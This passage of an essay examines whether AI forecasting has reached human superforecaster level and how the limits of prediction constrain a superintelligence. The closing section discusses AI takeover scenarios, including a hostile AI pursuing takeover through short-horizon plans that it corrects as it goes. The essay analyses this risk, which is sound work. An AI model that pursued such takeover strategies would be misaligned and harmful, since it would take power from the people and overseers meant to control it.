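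A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human predictions all date from 2024. The institute adjusts for this but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Many of the questions also concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data may matter more than judgement.

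AI has therefore caught up with the best human forecasters faster than many people expected, but it has not clearly passed them. This fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and the view that AI is on its way to a much higher level. If people are near the limit, AI's scores should level off at about this point. The AI team's score barely changed between spring and summer, but two seasons are too few to distinguish a plateau from noise. The blogger Scott Alexander, who usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, says in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he has found no decisive refutation of their prediction. He expects a decisive answer by 2028.

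Another result slightly favours a nearby limit. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done better than repeating that price. After correcting for the number of tests, none had, although the leading AI system and the superforecasters both came close. A market price may already contain most of what anyone can know about an election, or the test may have had too few questions to detect a small advantage.

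Success at these tournaments is also weak evidence of skill at choosing interventions. A manager needs to predict both how many fish a lake will hold next year and how many it would hold if the town banned fishing. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved but are still worse than the best human forecasters.

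Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Towns tend to ban fishing where stocks have collapsed, so lakes with a ban may well have fewer fish than lakes without one. "If there is a ban, there will be few fish" is then a good prediction but a bad reason to avoid a ban. The manager needs to know what the ban itself would change. The institute tests AI on such causal questions with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, which they can't do with a real ecosystem such as Macquarie Island's.

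Unlike the weather, people respond to predictions, which adds a difficulty to forecasting their behaviour. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out that carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, whereas governments and companies adjust to one another's moves. A published forecast that a fish stock will collapse might lead fishing crews to leave it alone, or to catch what they can while it lasts.

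### A rounder ball, or laws nobody can write down

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence has an upper limit. He calls it a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than to making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly round, further polishing makes little difference. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes these March 2026 remarks in his newsletter Noahpinion.

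On some tasks, a superintelligence could do little better than a person. If a bent coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, its true chance of heads is probably between 50% and 70%. A schoolchild can work out the best estimate, and a superintelligence that saw only the tosses could not narrow the range much. Chollet says individual people are not quite at the limit of intelligence, and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages by using computers and notebooks.

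Smith accepts that intelligence may have diminishing returns but thinks AI could still open up new areas of science. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human conversation with little success, but language models learned to converse anyway. Smith suggests that much of the world may follow "cloud laws", which are regular enough for a machine to use but too complicated for any person to grasp or explain. A research team would not find them either, because its members must share ideas in a form each can understand. He mentions turbulence and plasma as possible examples.

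The weather networks are a reasonable example, since they predict well using rules that nobody can read from their millions of numbers. But a complicated law takes a lot of data to learn. Language models learned from trillions of words, and the weather networks from forty years of global records, but even the longest population records in the survey of chaos had fewer than 200 counts. If ecosystems follow cloud laws, a superintelligence would have trouble finding them in records of that length, unless the same laws held across thousands of species and it could learn from all of them together.

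Smith also stresses that people can run as many copies of an AI as their computers allow, a benefit that doesn't require the AI to be brilliant. When Alexander tried an AI forecaster, it read 212 sources in five minutes and cost him $8, whereas a team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Few small lakes have their own ecologist, so giving each one a competent AI adviser might do more good than giving the Baltic Sea a brilliant one.

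### All-powerful, more capable or dangerous

People often conflate the claims that superintelligence could do anything, that it would be far more capable than people, and that it could be dangerous. The limits on prediction affect these three claims very differently.

The first claim is false because several tasks are impossible at any level of intelligence. For example, no superintelligence can forecast a noisy chaotic system indefinitely, or hold an unstable system steady with less information than the data-rate theorem requires.

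Limits on prediction don't refute the second claim. One reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson complains that they confuse it with the first, since a system can fall well short of omniscience and still have plenty of room to outperform people. He imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal and equipped with robot bodies. It would not know next month's weather, but it could count the fish in every lake on Earth and would probably manage most of those lakes better than anyone does now. Limits on prediction reduce the AI's lead over people in particular tasks, so estimating that lead requires examining the tasks one at a time.

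Limits on prediction rule out some scenarios in which a superintelligence is dangerous, but not the general worry. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in a takeover. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless because nobody could predict the chain. But AI Impacts notes that few people's concern depends on this story. A hostile AI could use plans that need no long forecasts and correct them as it went along. Its opponents would face the same limits, so it would only need to predict and react better than they do.

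Causing harm can also take less knowledge than preventing it. Restoring a fish stock requires some idea of how many fish there are, how fast they breed and what eats them, but a person could poison the lake without knowing any of this. On Macquarie Island, rabbits multiplied after a well-intentioned fifteen-year effort to remove cats, which followed a written plan. An AI with much greater power to act and the same gaps in its data could make similar mistakes on a larger scale without being hostile to anyone.
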